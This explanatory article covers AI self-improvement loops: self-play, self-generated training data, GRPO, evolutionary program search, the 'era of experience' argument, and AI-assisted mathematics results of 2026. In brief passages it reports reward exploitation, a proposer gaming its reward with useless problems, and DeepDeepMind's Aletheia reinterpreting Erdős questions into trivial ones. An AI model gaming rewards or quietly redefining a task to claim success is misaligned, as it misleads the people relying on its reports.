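# AI systems that generate their own training signal: self-play, self-generated data and evolutionary search

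## The parts of a self-improvement loop

Machine learning usually starts from examples made by people. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, first learns to predict the next word in a large body of human text, and its developers then train it on answers that people wrote or rated. A self-improvement loop replaces some of this human material with the system's own output. The system produces problems, attempts or scores. A training procedure uses them to improve the system, which then produces the next batch. The best-known case is AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned the board game Go entirely from games against itself. Since about 2022, researchers have built similar loops for language models that work on mathematics and programming. Most of them use reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, or an evolutionary algorithm, which improves a pool of candidate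 solutions by varying them and selecting the better ones.

### Four parts

Every self-improvement loop needs a source of problems, a producer of attempts, something that scores the attempts, and an update that uses the scores to change what comes next. For example, a person or a program might give a model that is practising addition the problem 348 + 276. The model writes out its working and an answer, and researchers call one complete attempt a rollout. A checker compares the answer with 624 and returns a reward of 1 or 0. The update then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside the network that determine its output, so that the model is more likely to produce the kind of working that led to 624. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability, and the rewards are its training signal, the information about which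 outputs to make more likely.

Researchers divide the loop in different ways. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (Chojecki, 2025) divides it into a generator, a verifier and an updater, and fits game-playing programs, language models and evolutionary optimizers into this scheme. The generator samples problems from a fixed battery of tasks. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer cycle that runs from acquiring and selecting data, through training, to refining answers when the model is used, with automatic evaluation throughout. It is useful to count the source of problems as a separate part because some methods in this field differ in little else.

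### What gives the score

A verifier is a program that decides whether an attempt is correct, for example by comparing a number with the known answer or running code against a set of tests. A learned judge is a model that scores attempts without a guarantee of being right, such as a network trained on human ratings or a language model instructed to grade. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, makes the same distinction and reserves "verifier" for evaluators with a guarantee of soundness. Most researchers call test suites verifiers too, though they are a borderline case by that standard, since a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that no test covers.

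Proof checkers are the strictest verifiers. In the programming language Lean, a person or a model can write a theorem and its proof as code, and a small core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the system's rules. In Tau Ceti, a project described on Lean's website, people set the direction, AI contributors write and review the code, and the kernel checks the proofs. Lean is also used in leading mathematical research. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It had formulated its results fully in Lean, according to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity from the following day.

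### Who supplies each part

Each part of a loop is closed if the system supplies it and open if people do, so a single loop can have both closed and open parts. Outside programs such as Lean's kernel fall in between, because people wrote them but they run unattended. Yang and colleagues still call a loop self-improvement if it relies on such a program, or even on a separate teacher model, as long as nobody has to label or correct anything while the loop runs.

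The table compares five ways of training or searching. In game self-play, a program learns by playing against itself. In proposer-solver training, which Absolute Zero uses, the same model writes problems as the proposer and attempts them as the solver.

| Method | Problems | Attempts | Score | What the update changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | People | People, who write the answers to imitate | None during training; people chose the answers beforehand | The model's weights |
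| Reinforcement learning on human-written problems | People | The model | A verifier with answers or tests from people, or a learned judge | The model's weights |
| Game self-play | Positions from the program's own games | The program, often with the help of search | The rules of the game | The program's weights |
| Proposer-solver training | The model, as proposer | The model, as solver | A verifier, or a signal computed from the model's own outputs | The weights of one or both roles |
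| Evolutionary program search | People, usually one problem at a time | A language model that rewrites earlier programs | An evaluator program, usually from people | The store of programs |

People design the update rule in all five. They also choose the game, programming language or subject area in which a system sets its own problems, so even a proposer that starts with no human examples works within limits that people set.

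The survey by Chen, Wang and Qu instead grades closure by who checks the improvement. In the least closed loops, a person reviews each change. In the middle grade, an automatic signal drives the loop, while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In a fully closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes with no human review. Nearly all the papers in the survey concern the middle grade. The two gradings can give different results for the same system. For example, a model may write all of its training problems while engineers inspect each new version before anyone uses it.

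### Sample, keep, fine-tune, repeat

The simplest form of reinforcement learning for language models is to sample attempts at a set of problems, fine-tune the model on the correct ones (that is, continue its training with them as examples), and repeat with the new model. Researchers call this expert iteration, a name from *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017), which applied the idea to the board game Hex. The "expert" was a tree search, which simulates thousands of continuations before choosing a move. The "apprentice" was a neural network that picks a move without searching, and it learned to imitate the expert's choices. The expert then used the improved apprentice to steer its search towards promising moves, which gave the apprentice better play to imitate.

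In one test, a search guided by an apprentice won 97% of its games against the same search without guidance. The guidance halved the speed of the search, but extra computation can explain little of the gap, because doubling the number of simulations in the unguided search gave a win rate of only 56%. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, runs the same cycle of search and imitation. The language-model recipe replaces the tree search with sampling answers and discarding the wrong ones.

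*STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), applied the recipe to written reasoning. The researchers started with GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, a large set of questions with known answers, and a few examples with the reasoning written out. The model wrote reasoning and an answer for each question. The researchers dropped every attempt that ended in a wrong answer, fine-tuned on the rest, and used the new model to generate the next training set. In each round they trained the original GPT-J on the new data, to avoid fitting one model more and more closely to its own output. They stopped when performance levelled off. People had supplied the questions and the correct answers, and the model generated the reasoning that connected them.

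The model could not learn from the questions it failed, so Zelikman and colleagues added a second step, called rationalization. They showed the model the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and added the result to the training set with the hint removed. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples in its prompt and 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers without reasoning. The loop raised this to 68.8% without rationalization and 72.5% with it, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3 about thirty times larger. On grade-school mathematics, the full method scored only 10.7%, against 5.8% for fine-tuning on answers without reasoning, and rationalization added little. The filter checks only the final answer, so on a question with five options a random guess passes one time in five, regardless of the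 reasoning before it.

Keeping only correct attempts amounts to giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Zelikman and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on the kept attempts approximates a policy gradient, the standard reinforcement-learning update, which shifts the weights in the direction that raises the expected reward. But failed attempts are dropped from the data, so the model isn't trained to make them less likely.

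### The group-relative update

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, makes use of the failures as well. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model attempts the same problem several times, and what counts for each attempt is how its reward compares with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean. Suppose the model makes 8 attempts and 2 succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(2 × 6)/8 = 0.433. Each success then gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the text of the successful attempts more probable and the text of the failures less probable, weighted by the size of each advantage.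 Rarer successes get larger advantages. A single success in 8 attempts would get +2.65, while 7 successes would get +0.38 each.

An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computation. Both methods limit how much a single update can change the model. DeepSeek's first experiment with GRPO used 64 attempts per question and took its rewards from a learned judge. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. GRPO can use rewards from any source, and later systems often replace the judge with a verifier.

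If all eight attempts at a problem succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem on that step. More generally, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the update equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards multiplied by the difference between the average direction that favours the correct attempts and the average direction that favours the incorrect ones. The standard deviation is largest, at 0.5, when half the attempts succeed. If the model solves a problem with probability p, all eight attempts have the same result with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is under 1% for p = 0.5 and about 66% for p = 0.05. From the recorded solve rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math collection, Bay and Yearick calculate that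 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all incorrect.

*DAPO* (2025), from researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reduces this waste by discarding groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and sampling more problems until the batch contains only mixed groups. Adding this filtering to the paper's other changes raised the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42% to 50%. A problem that provides no training signal on one step may still provide one on another. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) analyzed five training runs with groups of eight and found that hard problems contributed to an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 5.26 for easy ones. Of the 156 problems studied, every one contributed at least once across the five runs.

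A group of attempts also yields a measure of ability. In the example above only a quarter of the attempts are correct, yet the model plainly can solve the problem if it may try more than once. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it from n attempts, c of them correct, as

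pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. With 8 attempts and 2 successes, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79. The gap between the two can be wide across a whole test as well. Codex, the OpenAI model in that paper, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred, where a problem counted as solved if any of the attempts passed its tests.

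### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary algorithm has the same four parts, with names from biology. It keeps a population of candidate solutions. Variation produces altered copies of some of them, a fitness function scores the copies, and selection determines which candidates remain as starting points for the next round.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) illustrates evolutionary program search, the method of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, with a puzzle about networks. The goal is to connect 50 points with as many lines as possible without forming a triangle or a closed loop of four lines. A simple search would start with a random network, add or remove one line at a time, and keep any change that raises the score. Evolutionary program search instead varies short programs that generate networks. A language model reads some of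 the better programs so far and writes a modified one. The evaluator runs it, counts the lines in the resulting network and subtracts a penalty for forbidden shapes. Searching over programs can help because many highly regular networks have a short description as code, while a search that changes one line at a time can get stuck on an irregular network that no single change improves.

A person still has to set up the run. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the method to encryption software, the programmer provides task instructions, a starting program and the evaluator. The system then stores candidate programs in an archive. In *ThetaEvolve* (2025), each new program enters the archive with its score, and once the archive is full, the system ranks the programs by score or diversity and deletes some of them. Diversity matters because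 a weaker program that works differently may be a better starting point than another near-copy of the best one.

Evolutionary search differs from reinforcement learning mainly in that it usually updates the archive rather than the model's weights. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), a study of a problem about matrices, contrasts methods that adapt the weights to one problem with AlphaEvolve, which relies entirely on prompting an already trained model. Deleting the archive after such a run would lose the improved programs, because the model itself hasn't changed. After reinforcement learning, the model carries the change into every later problem, whether or not it helps there. Some systems combine the two and train the model while it searches.

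## The case that self-generated training is the missing element

Several of the researchers who built well-known self-improvement loops believe that such a loop is what AI still lacks for discovery without human direction. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Useful human data is finite, and it records what people already know.
2. A system that learns by imitating this data stays close to what people know.
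3. A system that tries out its own ideas and learns from the results can go further.
4. So discovery without human direction needs a system that makes its own training signal.

The conclusion does not quite follow from the premises. A system may be able to go beyond human knowledge by learning from its own trials, but it might also do so by combining known ideas that nobody had put together, or by testing ideas while it works on a problem, without training on the results. The mathematics that AI systems produced in 2026 is relevant to both of these alternatives.

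### Learning from experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) is the best-known statement of the argument. David Silver played a central role in AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning. They first argue that AI developers have already used, or will soon use, most of the data in mathematics, programming and science that could improve a strong system. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared data to fossil fuel in a December 2024 talk because there is only one internet and developers are using it up. Silver and Sutton add that more of the same data wouldn't be enough, because it cannot contain a theorem that nobody has found.

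People can also rate a model's answers instead of supplying examples, and Silver and Sutton see the same limit there. An expert who rates a plan judges it before anyone has tried it, so the model cannot learn a strategy that the expert undervalues. Silver and Sutton call this an "impenetrable ceiling". They propose using grounded rewards instead, which depend on what actually happens outside the model. For example, an expert can read a cake recipe and predict that the cake will be good, or somebody can bake the cake, eat it and report how it tasted. Both signals come from a person, but only the taster's report depends on how the cake turned out.

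Silver and Sutton also argue that a model that imitates human reasoning picks up its errors. One trained 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's laws. People got past each of these stages by running experiments. Silver and Sutton expect a system that doesn't test its ideas against the world to become an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge.

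Their main recent example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes formal proofs. It started from about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. In 2024 it reached silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence for the third premise. But AlphaProof began with human proofs, and it worked in a field where a program can check answers reliably and easily.

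AlphaZero's results could be checked just as easily, using the rules of its games, but Silver and Sutton concede that agents like it never moved from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones with vague rewards. Language models then brought breadth, but Silver and Sutton argue that the field gave up systems that could discover knowledge for themselves in exchange. They expect the "era of experience" to combine the two. An agent would act in the world for months or years, instead of answering one question at a time, and would learn from measurements such as exam results or the strength of a new material. A user might state a goal like getting fitter. A neural network would then choose and combine relevant measurements, such as heart rate and steps walked, and the user's feedback would correct its choices, so people would still decide what the agent works towards.

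Physical trials are harder to obtain than games or proofs. Harris (2025), in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, describes a panel discussion with Silver. Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad, a particle physicist, said that a reinforcement learner could in principle control the magnets that keep protons on course in CERN's Large Hadron Collider, but a single mistake would send the protons into the wall and melt the beam pipe. Kyle Cranmer, another particle physicist, added that even harmless experiments take time and money, whereas a Go program can play an enormous number of games almost for free. Silver agreed that reinforcement learning suits areas where mistakes have small consequences.

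In the essay, Silver and Sutton say the slowness of physical trials might make AI safer by limiting how fast a system could improve itself. They also see new risks, because people have fewer chances to step in when an agent acts alone for long periods, and an agent that doesn't reason like a human may be harder to interpret.

### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver has since left Google DeepMind to build such a system at Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever in Europe, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026). Its backers include Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund. In Morningstar's *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission*, the company describes a "superlearner"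 that discovers all its knowledge from its own experience, starting with basic motor skills. Huang and Lin, writing for Sequoia, another investor, say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the method uses no pre-training or imitation.

This goes further than the 2025 essay, in which experience would outgrow human data but not necessarily replace it. A system with no human data would test the argument more cleanly, because nobody could trace its discoveries to something it had read. It would also lack the kind of head start that human proofs gave AlphaProof. Silver's reason is partly one of principle. Harris reports that Silver told an audience in Heidelberg that supplying human knowledge leaves open the deepest question for AI, how a system can learn to solve problems for itself.

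Sutton has co-founded a different company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they consider synthetic data "a big mistake" and think the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so a system has to keep updating its approximations. This view is in tension with Ineffable's plan as Huang and Lin describe it, in which the agent learns "in a world built to teach it". If Sutton and Javed are right, an agent would eventually learn all it could from a built world, as it would from human text.

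### Where new problems would come from

A system that generates its own attempts can still run out of things to learn if its problems never change. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019), a paper on what Jeff Clune calls AI-generating algorithms, treats this as a central concern. Clune argues from the history of machine learning, in which learned solutions have repeatedly replaced hand-made ones. In computer vision, researchers first wrote the whole system by hand, then designed only the features, such as edge detectors, and from about 2012 let a network learn everything from data. Clune expects the same to happen to the network's architecture, the learning algorithm, and the environments and data that the system learns from. He also cites Darwinian evolution as an existence proof, because it is a simple process that produced the human mind, although it took an enormous amount of computation.

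Clune thinks generating environments is the hardest of the three. Self-play supplies an opponent that keeps improving, but the world around the players stays fixed, and no amount of self-play at Go will produce an agent that can drive or write poetry. So the algorithm would have to invent new environments, including the reward that defines success in each. It is unclear how to score these environments. Rewarding progress towards a very ambitious goal often fails, in Clune's view, because the early steps don't resemble the goal. A breeder who selected bacteria by IQ test scores would find no differences to select on. Engineers who set out to heat food faster would not have invented the microwave oven, which came out of radar research.

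Clune thought this path was somewhat more likely than hand-building to reach general AI first, though he said he was highly uncertain. Hand-building meant assembling a machine from dozens or hundreds of separately invented components. The field then turned to training one large network on human text, which fits neither description well.

By October 2025, that route had produced models that could at least attempt to write problems. That month, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving work, nevertheless said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that nobody had yet made two powerful ideas work for groups of large language models (LLMs). One was culture, in which models would write for one another and build up a shared store of knowledge. The other was self-play. "There's no equivalent of self-playing LLMs," he said, and he asked why one model couldn't write harder and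 harder problems for another to solve.

Taken literally, Karpathy's remark was out of date, because the Absolute Zero paper had described a system of this kind in May 2025. But his fuller claim was that he had seen nothing convincing. He attributed the gap to the models themselves, which still seemed to him like gifted children who don't really know what they are doing. On that view, models must become more capable before the loop can be productive, whereas Silver and Sutton expect the loop to create the capability.

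### Schaul's two hard conditions

In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024), Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind asks how much a system could improve with no contact with the outside world. He imagines a closed system that contains a learning agent, and an outside observer who measures how well the agent performs. Because the system is closed, the observer's measurements never reach the agent, so it has to learn from a stand-in, such as a reward function, built into the system at the start.

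Schaul argues that such an agent can master any desired capability if its feedback is informative and stays aligned with what the observer wants, its experience covers everything the observer cares about, and it has enough computing power and memory. He sets the last condition aside as a temporary problem. Feedback is difficult because the agent can correct its behaviour but not the reward function, so it can exploit a flaw in the reward for as long as the system runs. Coverage is a separate difficulty, because even a reward that ranks every possible output correctly can't reinforce the best one if the agent never produces it.

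In 2024 Schaul argued that no existing way of training language models gave good enough feedback for a closed system. Predicting the next word cannot take a model beyond its data. Human ratings make the system depend on people, and a learned judge that imitates those ratings can be exploited. He proposes using many narrow "language games", each with its own rules and scoring function, because a reliable score is easier to design for one narrow game than for everything at once. The system would still need a way to choose which games are worth playing, and he leaves open whether a good enough signal exists for making that choice.

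Schaul's worked example is a system for proving the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The agent reads and writes mathematical statements and proofs, and Lean checks the proofs. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each new proof of a statement in a fixed collection of theorems and conjectures. It can also formulate lemmas (intermediate results) and store them in a second collection, which starts empty. Over time it learns to write more reusable lemmas and proves a growing share of the first collection, until it proves the Riemann hypothesis and the observer stops the system. He points out that mathematics is an unusually easy case, because a proof checker removes most of the feedback problem.

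### Three results in mathematics

Two years later, on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis after working with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

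A person, Alpöge, chose both the problem and the starting point. After graduating from Harvard in 2014, he told a television channel that his dream was to solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. He started from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's proof depends on a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers, and the new proof replaces that technique with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. Accounts differ on who found the chain. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits Alpöge with the idea and Claude with finding the required length. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) says Alpöge steered the work to the right setting, then credits Claude with the whole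 step. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

Lean checked that the argument proves the theorem stated in the code, but people had to confirm that this theorem is the Riemann hypothesis. The work took about six weeks, and the published accounts mention no training of Claude during that time. Anthropic has not disclosed how it trained the version that Alpöge used.

OpenAI's results of October 6, 2026 involved much less human steering. The company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported that month in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. So people supplied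 the questions and the model did nearly all the rest. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project (November 2026) in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. Careful readers have to check the others. OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained this model either.

An earlier Google DeepMind experiment was less successful. Between December 2 and 9, 2025, a team ran the company's Aletheia system on all 700 questions by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. Aletheia runs on a version of Google's Gemini model. One component proposes a solution, another checks it for errors and a third revises it, until the checker accepts the result or the system reaches a limit on attempts. This loop improves the answer but doesn't change the model. Because the checker is a trained model that can make mistakes, people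 had to assess the answers afterwards.

The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* gives the results DeepMind published in February 2026. The team could clearly evaluate 200 answers, of which 137 were fundamentally wrong and 63 were mathematically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had asked. In the other 50, Aletheia had reinterpreted the question in a way that made it trivial. A proof checker would not have caught this, because it would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

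Those numbers soon went out of date. Thirteen solutions from 700 problems is 1.9%, while 372 from about 4,000 is 9.3%, although OpenAI's figure covers different problems and includes partial progress. Between September and late November, AI helped to solve hundreds of long-standing open problems, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*.

| | Riemann hypothesis | OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Aletheia on Erdős problems |
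|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problems | Alpöge | People, who supplied about 4,000 | DeepMind researchers, from a public database |
| Who produced the attempts | Claude, with Alpöge steering | An unreleased model, mostly from one prompt | Three components built on Gemini |
| What checked them | Lean, with people checking the theorem's statement | Proof code for about 45%, readers for the rest | A learned judge, then people |
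| Weight changes during the work | None reported | None reported | None reported |

### Did these systems already have the missing element?

All three systems grew out of models that learned from human text, and two of them have now proved things that no person had proved. Many researchers at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI think language models can go a long way, and to them this suggests that nothing essential was missing. The second premise was that a model trained on human text stays close to human knowledge. Whether that is true depends on what "close" means. OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the full Riemann hypothesis, on the same day as its 722 manuscripts. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times that the proof used many ideas people had "toyed with" but never managed to put together. The ideas were familiar, but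 Keating had not expected to see the result in his lifetime.

The full proof may be a stronger counterexample. In a March 2026 interview quoted by Understanding AI, the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize problems like this one because a solution should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Keating's first impression was that the proof looked quite different from the October one. It is too early to be sure how new the proof's ideas are, and Alpöge has admitted he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out. Mathematicians are also still reading a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, so humans may have been closer to proving the hypothesis than it seemed.

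Defenders of the argument can answer that these systems do much more than imitate. Silver and Sutton's claim was about imitation "in isolation", and their essay cites DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on reasoning problems as an early success of learning from experience. AI companies now routinely train their leading models this way, on problems with checkable answers. The discoveries of 2026 may therefore have come from a self-improvement loop that ran during training, before anyone posed the question. Outsiders cannot tell how much that loop contributed, because the companies have not published the details. Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or mainly brings out those a model already has.

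In a footnote to their essay, Silver and Sutton count any adaptation to feedback as reinforcement learning, including adaptation within a single conversation while the weights stay fixed. By that definition, a model that writes a proof in Lean, reads the error message and tries again is already learning from experience. This makes the third premise easier to defend but weakens the conclusion, because ordinary AI agents already work this way and need no new training signal to do it.

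The results are strong evidence against the claim that a system must train on its own discoveries while it is making them. They are much weaker evidence about whether a system can make discoveries without human direction, because people chose the problems in every case. Sometimes this took little judgement, since a program could send a model 4,000 known problems. But mathematicians had already done the harder work of deciding which questions deserved an answer, and for the Riemann hypothesis they did so over more than a century and a half. None of the three projects tested whether a system could come up with questions as good as those.

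All three were also in mathematics, where answers are unusually easy to check. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so a model could solve the hardest problems in those fields and still struggle to plan a wedding. The case for learning from experience is most interesting in fields where results take months to judge or success is hard to define, and the mathematical results of 2026 don't show whether the case holds there.

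A controlled experiment could settle part of the dispute. Researchers would train one copy of a pretrained model by reinforcement learning, leave another copy as it was, and give both the same open problems, computing budget and access to Lean. If the copy without reinforcement learning made comparable discoveries, it would be hard to argue that the training loop was essential. Only the companies that developed the models behind the 2026 results could run this experiment on them.

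## Self-play in games: how it works and where it fails

DeepMind ran a similar comparison for the board game Go in 2017. It trained two networks of the same design, one to predict the moves of strong human players and the other only on games against itself. The network trained on human games was better at predicting expert moves, but the self-taught one was beating it within 24 hours of training. The self-taught program was AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

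Self-play is much older than AlphaGo Zero. In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that improved its judgement of positions by playing against a copy of itself. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon came close to the best human backgammon players by adjusting its estimate of each position towards its estimate one move later. DeepMind's original AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, learned from human games before it used self-play, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from random moves.

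### How AlphaGo Zero learns

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. AlphaGo Zero's network takes a position as input and outputs **p**, a probability for each possible move, and v, a number between −1 and 1 that estimates whether the player to move will win.

The program doesn't simply play the most probable move. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations in 1,600 simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. At every step along the way, it takes the move with the highest value of

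Q + k × P × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + N)

Here P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of earlier simulations that tried it, and Q is the average value of the positions they reached. The total is the number of visits to all moves from that position, and k is a constant. At first the second term steers the search toward moves the network rates as probable. As N grows, this term shrinks and Q matters more. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates Q for every move on the path.

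The number of visits to each move then gives a new set of probabilities, **π**. Suppose the network gives move A 60% and move B only 10%, but the simulations that try A keep leading to bad positions a few moves later. The search shifts towards B, and if B ends up with 1,200 of the 1,600 visits, its probability in **π** is 75%. Researchers call search a policy improver because it uses the network's evaluations of later positions to correct its initial probabilities. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, the final network scored 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it.

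The program plays a whole game against itself in this way. For the first 30 moves, it picks each move at random with probability proportional to its visit count, so that the games vary. After that, it plays the most visited move. It also adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that any move might be tried. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. The program stores each position with its search probabilities **π** and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move won and −1 if not.

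Training then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce this loss:

loss = (z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes a wrong forecast of the result. If the network gave v = 0.4 and the player won, the penalty is 0.36, but if the player lost, it is 1.96. The second term multiplies the search probability of each move by the logarithm of the network's probability and sums the results. With its minus sign, this term is smallest when **p** equals **π**, so it trains the network to match the search probabilities without searching. The last term is the sum of the squared weights times a small constant, 0.0001, which discourages the network from fitting its training games too closely.

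The better network makes the next search stronger, as in expert iteration. Every 1,000 training steps, the latest network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over generating new games.

The first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master used the same learning algorithm but began with human games and had some hand-made inputs. It had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

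AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human sequences and eventually chose some new ones over them. But it was slow to learn ladders, zigzag chases across the board that human beginners learn early. DeepMind soon generalized the method in AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaZero beat the leading chess and shogi programs of the time, Stockfish and Elmo, as well as a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

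### What replaces the game

AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, but it relied on several features of Go that are hard to find elsewhere. One is its exact rules, which let the search compute the result of any sequence of moves. Programming and formal proof share this advantage because a computer can quickly run code or check a proof step. In other fields, a system might learn a model of how its surroundings respond. DeepMind's MuZero planned with a learned model instead of the rules and still played Go, chess and shogi about as well as systems given the rules. But it learned that model from an enormous number of games, and physical trials are much slower than simulated games.

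Go also provides a correct score automatically. Silver and colleagues still had to choose the scoring rules carefully, because the ones people use are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled their borders. They trained with Tromp-Taylor rules, which a computer can apply to any final position. Outside games, a proof checker comes closest to providing such a score, and many tasks have no good score.

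A program that plays itself always has an equally strong opponent, so each side wins about half the games. Results are most informative when either side could win, just as the group-relative update is strongest when half the attempts succeed. A proposer that writes new problems can partly replace the opponent, but *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that a sufficiently capable proposer could earn its reward with problems that teach the solver nothing useful.

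Search in Go reliably finds better moves than the network chooses alone. Language models usually rely on sampling and filtering instead, which doesn't identify the good steps in a long attempt. Step-by-step search is possible where a program can check each step, as in AlphaProof.

### Winning without improving

Each version of a program can beat the one before it without the program making any overall progress. Suppose a learner plays rock-paper-scissors and always chooses rock. The next version trains against it and learns to play paper. The third learns scissors, and the fourth goes back to rock. Each version beats the one before it in every game, but the fourth is the same as the first. AlphaGo Zero's 55% test would have accepted each new version, because it compares a new network only with the current best.

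A player can avoid this problem by choosing rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. This strategy breaks even on average against any opponent, and two players who both use it are at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone. An opponent can exploit any other mixture. If a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins 50% of games and loses 25%. If a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, the opponent gains an average of 0.25 points per game. A strategy's exploitability is the most that any opponent can gain against it on average.

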